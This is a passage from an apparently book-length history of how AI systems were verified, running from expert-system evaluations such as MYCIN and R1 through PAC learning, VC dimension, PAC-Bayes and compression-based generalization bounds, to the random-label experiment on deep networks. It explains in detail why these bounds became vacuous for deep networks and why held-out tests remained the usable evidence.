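The scores were low mainly because the specialists disagreed. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student at Stanford, reanalysed the ratings and found that two specialists agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent if they had tossed coins. He also scored the specialists' own prescriptions against their colleagues' ratings, and they averaged about 70 per cent. Half of the specialists scored higher than MYCIN and all the human prescribers, though they may have taken ideas from the ten prescriptions they were shown.

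The MYCIN team decided to count the program's advice as correct if it agreed with the experts, even when both were wrong. They rejected comparing the advice with what turned out to be wrong with the patient, because advice can be good given what anyone knew at the time and still miss the cause. For example, the program might recommend drugs against the four most likely bacteria when the patient has a rare fifth one that no expert expected. Recovery is no better as a measure, since patients can die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one.

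This is reasonable if the experts are good, but in some fields they aren't. Rushby cites a study of predictions of students' grades at the University of Oregon. The expert judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with the real grades, while a formula that weighted every piece of information equally reached 0.60. Rushby suggests that in fields like this, an expert system should at least have to beat a simple formula.

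Rushby also objected to the small number of test cases. R1, an expert system that worked out how to fit together the parts of VAX computers, was supposed to be tested on 50 orders in each round of its acceptance test. The testers cut this to ten and used the most recent orders, many of them trivial. R1 passed after five rounds. A year later, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40 to 50 per cent of them. Rushby thought tests like these showed that a system could work well, but not how often it worked badly.

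### Setting a minimum standard

Rushby thought much of the difficulty came from missing specifications. He wrote of requirements and specifications for AI software that "generally there aren't any". Without them, users might not notice a failure until much later, when somebody performed an autopsy or took an engine apart.

His remedy was for developers to specify whatever they could. An expert system has ordinary requirements, such as its input format and speed, and he thought these should be stated as precisely as for other software. Competence is harder to specify, and he divided it in two. The desired competency is how well the system should perform, which developers may be able to define only by comparison with human experts. The minimum competency is the worst performance allowed, which is often much easier to state.

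His example was a planner that his own institute, SRI, had built to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily identify the best loading plan, or check whether a given plan was the best. But crews sometimes drop equipment by parachute, and the aircraft has to stay balanced while they move heavy loads inside it and push them out. That requirement is precise, so a second program can take any plan, calculate the aircraft's centre of gravity at each stage of unloading, and reject the plan if the balance goes outside the limits.

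Rushby hoped that developers could prove some minimum requirements, and showed how with a toy system for packing groceries. A bag may break at 30 pounds. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds, and medium and small ones up to 2. A bag is full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium ones, 24 small ones or an equivalent mixture. The proof uses an invariant, as Hoare's proofs about loops do. Every bag starts below 30 pounds, so if no rule can take a bag from below 30 to 30 or more, no bag will break.

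The rule for large items adds one only to a bag that is empty or holds fewer than six large items and nothing else, so the bag can reach at most 24 pounds. The rule for medium items also keeps the bag to 24 pounds. But the rule for small items allows one in any bag that is not full, including a bag that already holds 14 small items weighing 28 pounds in total. Adding another brings the bag to 30 pounds, so the proof fails and shows which rule to fix. Testing every order of up to 100 items would have taken more than 10^77 runs.

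Preece found several successful proofs of this kind for rule-based systems, but nearly all were for toy systems such as the grocery packer or noughts and crosses, and even these took a great deal of effort. The only industrial-scale success he found was a project at IBM.

There was also little pressure to do better. Rushby quotes two engineers, Green and Keyes, who described a vicious circle. Customers did not require verification and validation of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it. Nobody knew how because nobody had done it, and nobody did it because customers did not require it.

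### Which methods found the faults?

By the end of the 1990s, developers had many methods to choose from, but hardly anyone had compared them. In his 2001 review of the evidence, *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, Preece found only five studies.

Some studies compared rule checkers with two kinds of testing. In function-based testing, the tester chooses cases based on what the system is supposed to do. In structure-based testing, the tester chooses cases that exercise as many of the rules as possible, an idea that researchers later tried on neural networks. In most of the studies, researchers planted faults in a system and counted how many each method found.

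| Study | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | A 41-rule system for chip manufacturing, with planted faults from three stages of development | Function-based tests found 62 to 92 per cent of the faults, depending on the stage; structure-based tests found 54 to 74 per cent; a simple rule checker found 19 to 38 per cent |
| SRI | A 100-rule aerospace system, with only its own real faults | Real faults, but no controlled comparison of manual testing with a simple rule checker |
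| Concordia | Four working systems with 170 to 1,060 rules or similar items, checked with COVER | Genuine faults in all four |
| SAIC | Two nuclear-power systems with planted faults, which people searched with or without a checking tool | With a tool, people found almost twice as many faults in 18 per cent less time, with half as many false alarms |
| Savoie | Three versions of a 207-rule aerospace system, each with different planted faults | Two rule checkers and a structure-based test generator together found at least 61 per cent of the faults in each version |

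The Minnesota figures favour testing, but that system was small enough to test on every possible input, which real ones rarely are. The rule checker was also weak, because it only compared pairs of rules. The Concordia study used a much better checker, COVER, on real systems and found, for example, 40 conflicts in a health-service planning system. But it did not compare COVER with any other method, and Preece was testing his own tool.

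A controlled experiment by SAIC, an American contractor, gives good evidence that a checker helps people who would otherwise just read through the rules. People using an improved version of COVER found 59 per cent of the planted faults. The figure was 69 per cent with a more advanced tool, which the researchers simulated because it did not exist. They did not compare either tool with testing.

Preece thought the Savoie study, which he worked on, gave the best evidence for combining methods. Each of the three tools reliably found only about 27 to 35 per cent of the faults, but they mostly found different ones, with fewer than 29 per cent of the detected faults caught by more than one tool. The test generator found its share with tests that exercised less than half of the rules. But the study used only three altered copies of one system, which is too few to say much about expert systems in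 general.

Most developers used simpler methods anyway. Preece cites a survey by Daniel O'Leary in which people who built expert systems for business most often checked them by inspection. This usually meant asking an expert to read through the rules, and Preece considered it arguably the least reliable method. So even when AI consisted of handwritten rules that a logician could analyse, developers relied largely on expert review and test cases.

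Preece concluded that the field's knowledge of which methods worked was "very limited". The five studies had used different systems, tools and kinds of fault, so their results were almost impossible to combine. He added that such knowledge was hardly better in ordinary software engineering. He found no data on the effectiveness of formal proof, and few documented cases of anyone using it to check an expert system against its users' requirements.

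## What could learning theory guarantee?

Proofs and rule checkers worked on rules that a person had written down. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) considered skills that people have but cannot put into rules, such as recognising a table. He asked when a machine could learn such a skill from examples with a mathematical guarantee. Nobody would have to specify the task or read the learned program. A theorem about how the machine learned would limit how often the program could be wrong on new cases, before anyone had tested it.

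Valiant used the same simple logic as expert systems such as MYCIN. In one of his examples, a robot teaches other robots to recognise elephants by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. Suppose the robots can observe 20 yes-or-no attributes, and elephants are exactly the things that have some of these and lack some others. A learner starts with all 40 conditions, such as "has tusks" and "has no tusks". Whenever it sees an elephant, it crosses off every condition that the elephant fails to meet. It accepts only things that meet all the remaining conditions. It never crosses off a condition that all elephants meet, so it never mistakes anything else for an elephant. But it may reject an unusual elephant because it has seen too few of that kind.

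Valiant showed that if there are S conditions to cross off, 2h(S + ln h) examples give the learner at least a 1 − 1/h chance of missing no more than 1/h of elephants. For 40 conditions and h = 100, about 8,900 elephants give it a 99 per cent chance of missing at most 1 in 100, however common or rare each kind of elephant is. The approach became known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning because the guarantee allows for a small chance of an unlucky sample and a small error rate.

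Valiant's learning guarantee holds only if what is being learned has a description of the assumed form. Valiant also doubted that machines could learn everything that is easy to compute. A secure code is easy to compute with the key, but a machine that could learn it from examples would have broken it.

### From one rule to a thousand

The simplest guarantee of this kind takes a few lines to derive. Let a rule be any program that answers yes or no. Its training error is the fraction of the n training examples that it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it is wrong about a new example from the same source.

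Start with one rule that somebody chose before seeing the data. Each example is then like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the training error is too low by ε or more:

P(true error − training error ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

For 10,000 examples and a gap of 2 percentage points, this chance is at most e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000.

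A learning program chooses its rule after seeing the data, so the rule's error on that data can be far below its true error. If 1,000 rules each guess at random on ten yes-or-no examples, any one of them has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62 per cent. A program that picks the best rule would therefore often report a training error of zero for a rule that is wrong half the time on new examples.

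The remedy is to make the guarantee hold for every rule at once. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact called the union bound. If the program chooses from a finite class H containing |H| rules, the chance that any of them has a gap of ε or more is at most |H| e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk we are willing to take, and solving for ε gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

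true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves a version that limits gaps in both directions, which replaces |H| with 2|H|.

For 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is about 6.9 and ln(1/δ) about 3.0. Their sum divided by 20,000 is about 0.0005, and the square root of that is 0.022. So if the chosen rule gets 3 per cent of the training examples wrong, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error is at most 5.2 per cent. With a million rules, the margin would rise only from 2.2 points to 2.9, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of rules.

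This bound is still loose for neural networks. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the weight can take 2^32 values, so a network with 100 weights is one of 2^3,200 possible rules. The margin for 10,000 examples is then 33 percentage points. With 1,000 weights it is 105 points, which makes the bound vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

### Counting answers instead of rules

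Suppose a rule calls patients ill if their temperature is above some cut-off. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs, so the bound for a finite set of rules does not apply. But given 10,000 patients with different temperatures, a rule's answers depend only on how many of those temperatures are above its cut-off. That number can be anything from 0 to 10,000, so the rules produce only 10,001 different sets of answers.

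Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, built a general bound on this count, a result that Vapnik and Chervonenkis already had in draft in Moscow in 1966. They call the largest number of different sets of answers that a class can give on r examples its growth function, m(r). Their proof imagines a second sample of the same size. If some rule's training error is far from its true error, then it is probably also far from its error on the second sample. The two samples together contain only 2n examples, so the class can give at most m(2n) sets of answers on them, and the union bound works again. The chance that any rule in the class has a gap of more than ε comes out as at most

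4 m(2n) e^(−ε²n/8)

For the temperature rules, with 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, this gives a margin of about 10.7 points. The margin is wide, mainly because the proof uses loose constants, but it holds for infinitely many rules and any population of patients.

The bound is useful only if m(2n) grows slowly. A class shatters a set of examples if its rules can give every possible combination of answers on them. Its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. The temperature rules shatter any one patient, since the cut-off can be above or below that patient's temperature. They can't shatter two, because no cut-off classifies the cooler patient as ill and the warmer one as healthy, so their VC dimension is 1. If we also allow rules that classify patients as ill below a cut-off, the VC dimension rises to 2. For straight lines that divide points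 on a plane, it is 3.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class either shatters sets of every size or has a growth function that is at most a fixed power of the number of examples. In the second case, the exponential term in the bound eventually outweighs the growth function. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected this work to Valiant's. Their theorem, as Zhao states it, is that a class can be learned from examples under every possible distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

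A class of rules can have infinite VC dimension even if it has only one adjustable parameter. Zhao gives the example of rules that answer yes wherever the wave sin(ax) is positive, where a is the parameter. On suitably chosen points, however many there are, one can match any pattern of answers by making the wave oscillate fast enough.

Because VC dimension depends on the worst set of examples anyone could choose, it may overstate the risk on ordinary data. Rademacher complexity uses the data's own distribution instead. It is the average correlation between labels assigned by coin toss and the rule that best matches them, taken over many rounds of tosses. For example, suppose there are three patients, and each rule calls people ill either above or below a cut-off. The rules can match six of the eight possible labellings exactly. In the other two, the middle patient differs from both neighbours,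 so the best rule gets two right and one wrong, a correlation of 1/3. The average is (6 + 2/3)/8, or about 0.83, and it falls towards zero as the number of patients grows.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, defined the quantity as twice this average. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule's true error is at most its training error plus the average correlation plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). Their bound is never much worse than one based on VC dimension and can be considerably better. But for most interesting classes, finding the rule that best fits random labels is computationally hard. If the class can fit any labels, as large networks could in later experiments, the correlation is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

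### How many examples does a network need?

By the late 1980s, people were training networks to pronounce text, predict the structure of proteins and play backgammon, and they had to guess how large a network their data could support. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, answered this for networks whose units each output one of two values. They showed that such a network with W weights and N units has a VC dimension of at most 2W log₂(eN), where e is about 2.718. The capacity of these networks does, therefore, roughly follow the number of weights.

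From this they derived a sufficient number of training examples for a target error ε:

(32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

If a network's weights classify all but a fraction ε/2 of that many examples correctly, the network will almost certainly classify all but a fraction ε of new ones correctly, however the weights were found. For a network with 1,000 weights and 50 units and a target error of 10 per cent, the formula gives about 3.1 million examples. Baum and Haussler said the constant 32 was undoubtedly too high and suspected that the logarithm was unnecessary. Without the constant and the logarithm, the formula becomes W/ε, or 10,000 examples for the same network. This matched the engineer Bernard Widrow's rule of thumb of ten examples per weight for 90 per cent accuracy, which Baum and Haussler said worked fairly well in practice.

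They also proved that for networks with one hidden layer (a single layer of units between the inputs and the output), any training method that uses fewer than about W/ε examples will sometimes fail on some distribution, though not necessarily on the data people actually have. The result also covered only units with two output values. Pascal Koiran and Eduardo Sontag later showed that networks whose units have smoothly varying outputs can have a VC dimension of at least the square of the number of weights, which would be at least a million for the small network above.

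In practice, networks often did well with far fewer examples than weights. In *The Sample Complexity of Pattern-Classification with Neural Networks*, Bartlett (1998) proposed that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. A network usually produces a number whose sign gives the answer, so it can be right by a wide or a narrow margin. Bartlett replaced shattering with a stricter test, in which the class must produce every combination of answers by at least a margin γ. The sine rules, for example, shatter large sets by raising *a* without limit. If *a* has a maximum, the wave can't change much between two nearby points, so on an interval of fixed length it can shatter only a limited number of points by a given margin.

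Bartlett considered networks with l layers in which the weights entering each unit have absolute values that add up to at most A. The true error is at most the share of training examples that the network fails to get right by the margin, plus a term that grows roughly as

(cA)^(l(l+1)/2) √(ln d / n)

where d is the number of inputs and c is a constant. The number of units does not appear, so a network could in principle be of any width and still have a guarantee. The result also gave a reason for two habits that practitioners already had, penalising large weights and stopping training early, since both keep weights small. The weakness is the exponent. Doubling A multiplies the term by 8 in a network of two layers and by 32,768 in one of five, so the bound suits shallow networks with very small weights.

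### A test set is the easy case

Suppose developers finish training a network and then collect 10,000 fresh examples. The network may have billions of weights, but the developers fixed all of them before collecting the examples, so for these examples it is a single rule. |H| is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the finite-class bound shrinks to

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

At 95 per cent confidence the margin is 1.2 points, however large the network is, so a network that gets 2 per cent of the test examples wrong has a true error of at most 3.2 per cent. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends calculating the limit directly from the probabilities of coin tosses instead of using Hoeffding's approximation. In this case, the direct calculation lowers the limit to about 2.25 per cent.

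The developers must choose the network before they see the test examples. If they score 1,000 finished networks on the same test set and keep the best, they are again choosing from a class of 1,000 rules, and the margin returns to 2.2 points.

In the textbook chapter *A Little Learning Theory*, Forsyth writes that held-out error is a very good predictor of later error, while bounds derived from training error are "far too loose to have any practical significance". That is a fair judgment of their numerical accuracy. But a test set can only measure a network that already exists, and its examples can't be used for training. Valiant and his successors wanted to know in advance how much data would be enough, and why learning from data should work at all.

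### The same source, and on average

Every bound above assumes that the training or test examples and the new cases come independently from the same source. Langford calls this the "only unverifiable assumption" in his results. His example is a program that forecasts rain. Today's weather resembles yesterday's, so 100 consecutive days give less information than 100 independent ones, and the margin calculated from n = 100 is too narrow.

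Distribution shift also breaks this assumption. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, point out that people in high-altitude cities have lower blood oxygen than people at sea level. A larger sample from the coast would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be wrong for patients in La Paz.

Error here also means disagreement with the labels in the data, and the labelers may agree with each other no more often than MYCIN's judges did.

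Even when these assumptions hold, the bounds limit only the average error. A network with a true error of 1 per cent could be wrong about every child, if children make up 1 per cent of patients. The one-line program overflows on a single input, so by this measure it is almost perfect if inputs arrive at random, even though it cannot be proved correct in Hoare's logic for a machine that wraps around. Valiant accepted this consequence, writing that a learned program's behaviour on "unnatural inputs is irrelevant". That is reasonable when a program meets only ordinary inputs, but much less so when somebody can search for the one input that fails and supply it on purpose.

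## Why did the classical guarantees fail for deep networks?

The theorems of learning theory hold for deep networks, but they stopped being useful there because their upper limits on the error rate exceeded 100 per cent, even for networks that made few mistakes in practice. An experiment that appeared online in 2016, and at a conference in 2017, showed that the networks' capacity really was large. Until then, researchers could blame loose constants in the theorems, or hope that it was much smaller than the number of weights suggested.

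### Learning labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with one drawn at random, so a frog might be labelled a ship, and the labels no longer had any relation to the images. Then they trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network from Google, on the relabelled photographs. This version had 1,649,402 weights.

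The network got all 50,000 random labels right but scored 9.78 per cent on the test images, no better than guessing. When trained in the same way on the true labels, the same network also reached 100 per cent on the training images but scored 85.75 per cent on the test images, or about 89 per cent when the training included randomly cropped copies.

Memorising noise was easy. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer and needed no change to the settings. The network also fitted its training set when the team scrambled each image's pixels or replaced them with random ones. When they corrupted only some of the labels, it still fitted every one, and its test error rose steadily with the share of bad labels. It was apparently learning whatever real pattern remained and memorising the rest. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception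 network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing.

Practitioners had long used techniques that discourage memorising, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. These helped but did not explain the networks' good test results. Without weight decay or cropping, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further without any such aids, from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, but a network with both weight decay and dropout still fitted 91 per cent of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet, an older design, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay.

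Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network can fit any labels on n different examples with d inputs each, using only 2n + d weights. The construction turns each example into a single number, a weighted sum of its inputs, and sorts the examples by that number. The first unit switches on just before the first example, the second between the first and second examples, and so on. Only one unit is active for the first example, so we can choose that unit's output weight to give the right label. The second example activates two units, and we choose the second unit's weight to correct the first unit's error. Each later example activates one more unit, whose weight we can set the same way, so the network fits every label. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in Inception.

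### Measures that ignore the labels

The simplest bound from learning theory, the one for a finite class of rules, was hopeless for Inception before anyone shuffled a label. With 32 bits for each of 1,649,402 weights, the class contains 2^52,780,864 rules, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 36.6 million. Dividing by twice the number of training images and taking the square root gives the margin:

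√(36,600,000 / 100,000) ≈ 19.1

That is 1,910 percentage points, and it would take about 18 million training images to bring the margin down even to 100.

Training would never reach most of those settings of the weights, so a subtler measure might have done better, but the random labels rule out three of the main candidates. VC dimension does not depend on the data at all. Rademacher complexity depends on the images but not on their labels. Uniform stability is the most that replacing one training example can change a trained model's error on any example, and it depends only on the training method. Each measure therefore gives the same margin for true labels as for random ones. With random labels, the actual gap between training and test accuracy was 90 points, so a valid margin must be at least 90 points. That same margin applies to the network trained on true labels, where the gap was 14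 points.

Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum here, so its bound is vacuous. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bound is also vacuous if the class can shatter all n training images. The growth function is then at least 2^n, or about e^(0.69n), while the term that should offset it shrinks only as e^(−n/8), even for a gap of 100 percentage points between training and test error. Zhang and colleagues did not try every labelling, and they used ten classes where these formulas assume two, but their theorem about two-layer networks leaves little doubt about the conclusion.

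Bartlett's idea of measuring the size of the weights instead of their number did not give useful guarantees for deep networks either. His 1998 result does not cover the units that modern networks use, which turn negative totals into zero, and later versions that do cover them give enormous bounds. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) calculated a recent bound of this type for a CIFAR-10 network. The bound was about 4 × 10^21 per cent, while the network's test error was 5.84 per cent.

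### PAC-Bayes

The finite-class bound treats every rule alike, but nothing in its proof requires this. Before seeing the data, we can divide the allowed risk δ unequally and give each rule h a share P(h), as long as the shares add up to no more than 1. The margin for rule h is then

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Equal shares give the old bound again. If we instead give larger shares to the rules we favoured in advance, their margin stays small however many other rules the class contains. The class's ability to memorise noise then doesn't matter, as long as training on real data leads to one of the favoured rules.

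PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, extends this from single rules to random choices among rules. P becomes a probability distribution over networks that we fix before seeing the data, and Q is the distribution we settle on afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q has moved from P. Its unit is the nat, which is to natural logarithms what the bit is to logarithms in base 2. One form of the theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

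true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / 2(n − 1))

where both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q. For a neural network, Q can be the trained weights with some random noise added to each. More noise means that we specify the weights less precisely, which usually lowers the divergence, but too much noise raises the training error. The bound is good if the trained network sits in a wide region of networks that work almost as well.

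Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, searched for such regions. They trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images from MNIST. They centred P on each network's random initial weights. After training, they adjusted the weights again, along with the amount of noise on each one, to make the bound as small as possible.

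For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats and the noisy network's training error was at most 2.8 per cent. The formula above gives a bound of about 24.5 per cent, and the sharper form of the theorem that Dziugaite and Roy used gives 16.1 per cent. Their bounds for six networks ranged from 16.1 to 22.3 per cent. When they trained on random labels instead, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound correctly became vacuous.

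This was an advance, since the best known limits on these networks' VC dimensions ran from 26 million to 187 million. But held-out data gave an error bound of about 3 per cent with far less work. The PAC-Bayes bound also covers only the randomized network, which draws fresh weights every time it classifies an image, and not the original network, which made fewer test errors.

### Turning the noise around

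Many researchers responded to the random-label experiment by shrinking the class of networks that a bound had to cover. Ordinary training on real data might reach only a small set of well-behaved networks, in which case a bound could ignore the rest. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) doubted that this approach could work.

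They first tested some of the new bounds on a five-layer network trained on MNIST one image at a time. With ten times as much training data, the test error fell by roughly 60%, but the bounds became almost five times larger. The bounds depended on how far the weights moved during training, and the weights moved further with more data. Training on larger batches of images reduced the problem.

Nagarajan and Kolter's main argument concerns uniform convergence, the method behind most of the classical bounds. Researchers use it to prove that, for nearly every possible training sample, every rule in a class has an error on the sample close to its true error. Nagarajan and Kolter built a simple classifier that learns well, but for which this method cannot give a useful bound.

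Each input to the classifier has a signal part, which points in opposite directions for the two classes, and a noise part, which has far more coordinates than there are training examples. In training, the classifier reverses the inputs from the negative class, then adds up all the inputs. It scores an example by comparing it with this sum. The signal contributes 4 points towards the right answer on every example. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 more, because the sum contains that example's own noise. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the sum and mostly cancels. With 1,000 noise coordinates for every training example, the noise typically moves a new example's score by only about 1 point, so the classifier is nearly always right on new examples.

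If we reverse the noise in every training example but leave the signal and the label alone, the scores drop to about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets the whole set wrong. Yet this reversed set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, because any noise vector is as likely as its reverse.

A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of unlucky samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Each classifier has its own reversed set, a sample it gets entirely wrong despite having almost no true error, and there are far too many of these sets to exclude them all. The bound must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between a classifier's error on a sample and its true error. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all with tiny true errors.

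Nagarajan and Kolter found the same thing in an actual network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one slightly larger than the other. Its test error fell with more training data, but when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them.

The "may" in the paper's title is fair because both tasks are artificial, the training used no weight decay or similar penalty, and the proof covers only bounds that limit the gap in both directions, though nearly all existing bounds do. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that real networks also have a simple overall pattern with many tiny irregularities around the training points. Randomizing or compressing a network might smooth out these irregularities, which would explain why the bounds that give useful numbers apply to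 altered networks. None of this affects a held-out test, since fresh examples are extremely unlikely to be the training set in reverse.

### Guarantees from a file size

Another way to choose the shares P(h) is to give larger ones to networks that compress to small files. The procedure in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) is to train a network, measure its training error, compress the network and measure the file size. If the file has C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, and this bound replaces ln(1/P(h)) in the margin above.

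With 50,000 training images, a margin of 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence requires compressing the network into a file of less than about 180 bytes, whereas Inception's weights take up 6.6 million bytes at 32 bits each. Researchers get such small files by letting training move the weights along only a few fixed random directions, then storing the rounded distance moved along each. The directions don't count towards the file size because anyone can regenerate them. Wilson cites a 2022 result in which Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed that the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights was no more than 16.6 per cent.

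Language models posed two new problems. Their training text is not a set of independent examples, because each token (a word or piece of a word) depends on those before it. Their loss also has no upper limit. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Lotfi and colleagues produced the first non-vacuous bounds for such models in 2024 by treating whole documents as the independent examples. But *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that this required compressing the models more than 100-fold, which badly degraded their performance.

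Finzi and colleagues count tokens instead of documents, which gives them far more data points. Their bound limits the expected loss if each token of the training text were redrawn, given the text before it. They assume about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. If each weight takes 3 bits after rounding, the model's description comes to about a ninth of a nat per training token.

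They then work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, where random guessing gives a loss of about 11 nats per token. The largest term in the bound is a ninth of that, or 1.2 nats. Another 0.5 comes from mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions so that no loss can be infinite. Rounding the weights adds 0.1, and variation in the loss adds 0.03. The total gap is about 1.8 nats per token, compared with a training loss of about 2.

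The bound guarantees a loss of no more than about 3.8 nats, which is far better than guessing but almost double the model's training loss. It applies to a rounded and smoothed version of the model, not the original. On the Pythia family of open models, the bound improved as the models grew, because rounding degraded larger models less and their losses varied less. That helps explain why training ever larger models has kept working, which was the paper's aim. But a test gives a much better estimate than the bound of how well a particular model predicts text.

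By 2026 researchers had extended the method to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model trains on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a teacher model in the usual way. They then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting as little as one number on top of a frozen base model, and rounded the result. Only this update counts towards the file size, on the assumption that the base model is independent of the training problems.

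A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The proof treats the random draws as an extra input, so that the same problem with the same draws always produces the same answer. The guarantee Zhu and colleagues obtained is tight. Across mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of what the trained students scored. The students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's performance, but there is no guarantee for the teacher itself.

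Two other projects from 2026 cover the original model, but both need data from outside its training set. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) froze GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B and used a second network to break their internal activity into features. Their bound depends on how many of these the held-out text activates. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model's loss on the same text would give a tighter bound, but they prefer their own because it links performance to the model's internal structure.

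Bazinet and colleagues train a simpler stand-in whose error existing methods can bound, then count how often it disagrees with the original on images not used to train the original. If the stand-in is wrong at most 10 per cent of the time and the two disagree at most 5 per cent of the time, the original is wrong at most 15 per cent of the time. These images need no labels, so they are easy to collect. For the CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.84 per cent, the bounds ran from 17 to 82 per cent, depending on the stand-in. The best stand-in learned from a random part of the training data and used the rest as a test set, so even that result relied on a test. The simple test-set formula with 10,000 labelled images would give the original network a bound of about 7.4 per cent at the same 99 per cent confidence.

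Than and Phan (2025) make a stronger claim in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*. They report useful bounds for 30 unaltered ImageNet networks, including a bound of 30 per cent for a network with a validation error of 20 per cent. There is good reason to doubt this claim, because the margin in their computable bound depends on how the data are spread out and not on the network. The margin would therefore be just as small for the ImageNet network that memorised random labels, with a training error under 5 per cent and a test error of 99.9 per cent. Bazinet and colleagues also tried this bound on their CIFAR-10 network and got 91 per cent, slightly worse than the error rate from guessing.

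### Was it ever a mystery?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". Wilson replies that the compressed size of the trained network had been such a measure all along. He agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail, but says that PAC-Bayes and bounds that weight hypotheses unequally are decades old and pass the random-label test. They give a useful bound for a network that learns real labels, because it compresses well, but not for one that memorises noise.

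He also argues that this behaviour is not unique to deep networks. He fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows for the higher powers. The polynomial follows a simple curve when the data do, but passes through every point when the data are pure noise. Zhang and colleagues had noticed something similar in a much simpler kind of model, with no layers to train, which fitted every MNIST training label exactly and still misclassified only 1.2 per cent of the test digits.

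Wilson's explanation is largely right, though he admits it is still an open question why larger networks should compress better. But it does not restore the older theory's promise, which was that Baum and Haussler could tell an engineer before training how many examples a network of a given size would need. Nobody knows how well a network will compress until training is over, and by then testing it is usually easier and more accurate.

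The random-label experiment undercut the hope of a useful guarantee before testing, but it gave no reason to distrust held-out tests. If nobody used CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images to choose the Inception network, its 14.25 per cent test error lets us be 95 per cent confident that its true error is at most about 15.5 per cent. The same test also shows that the network that memorised random labels performs badly, whereas the classical bounds could not tell the two networks apart.

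Tests of this kind and generalization bounds, however tight, provide little information about rare harmful behaviour, because both concern averages. Suppose a language model goes badly wrong on one token in 100,000, adding 10 nats of loss each time. Its average loss rises by only 0.0001 nats, which would be undetectable even if the gap were thousands of times smaller than the one Finzi and colleagues could prove. The loss also measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the text the model generates may matter more, and their bound does not cover it.

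## How did test scores become the standard evidence?

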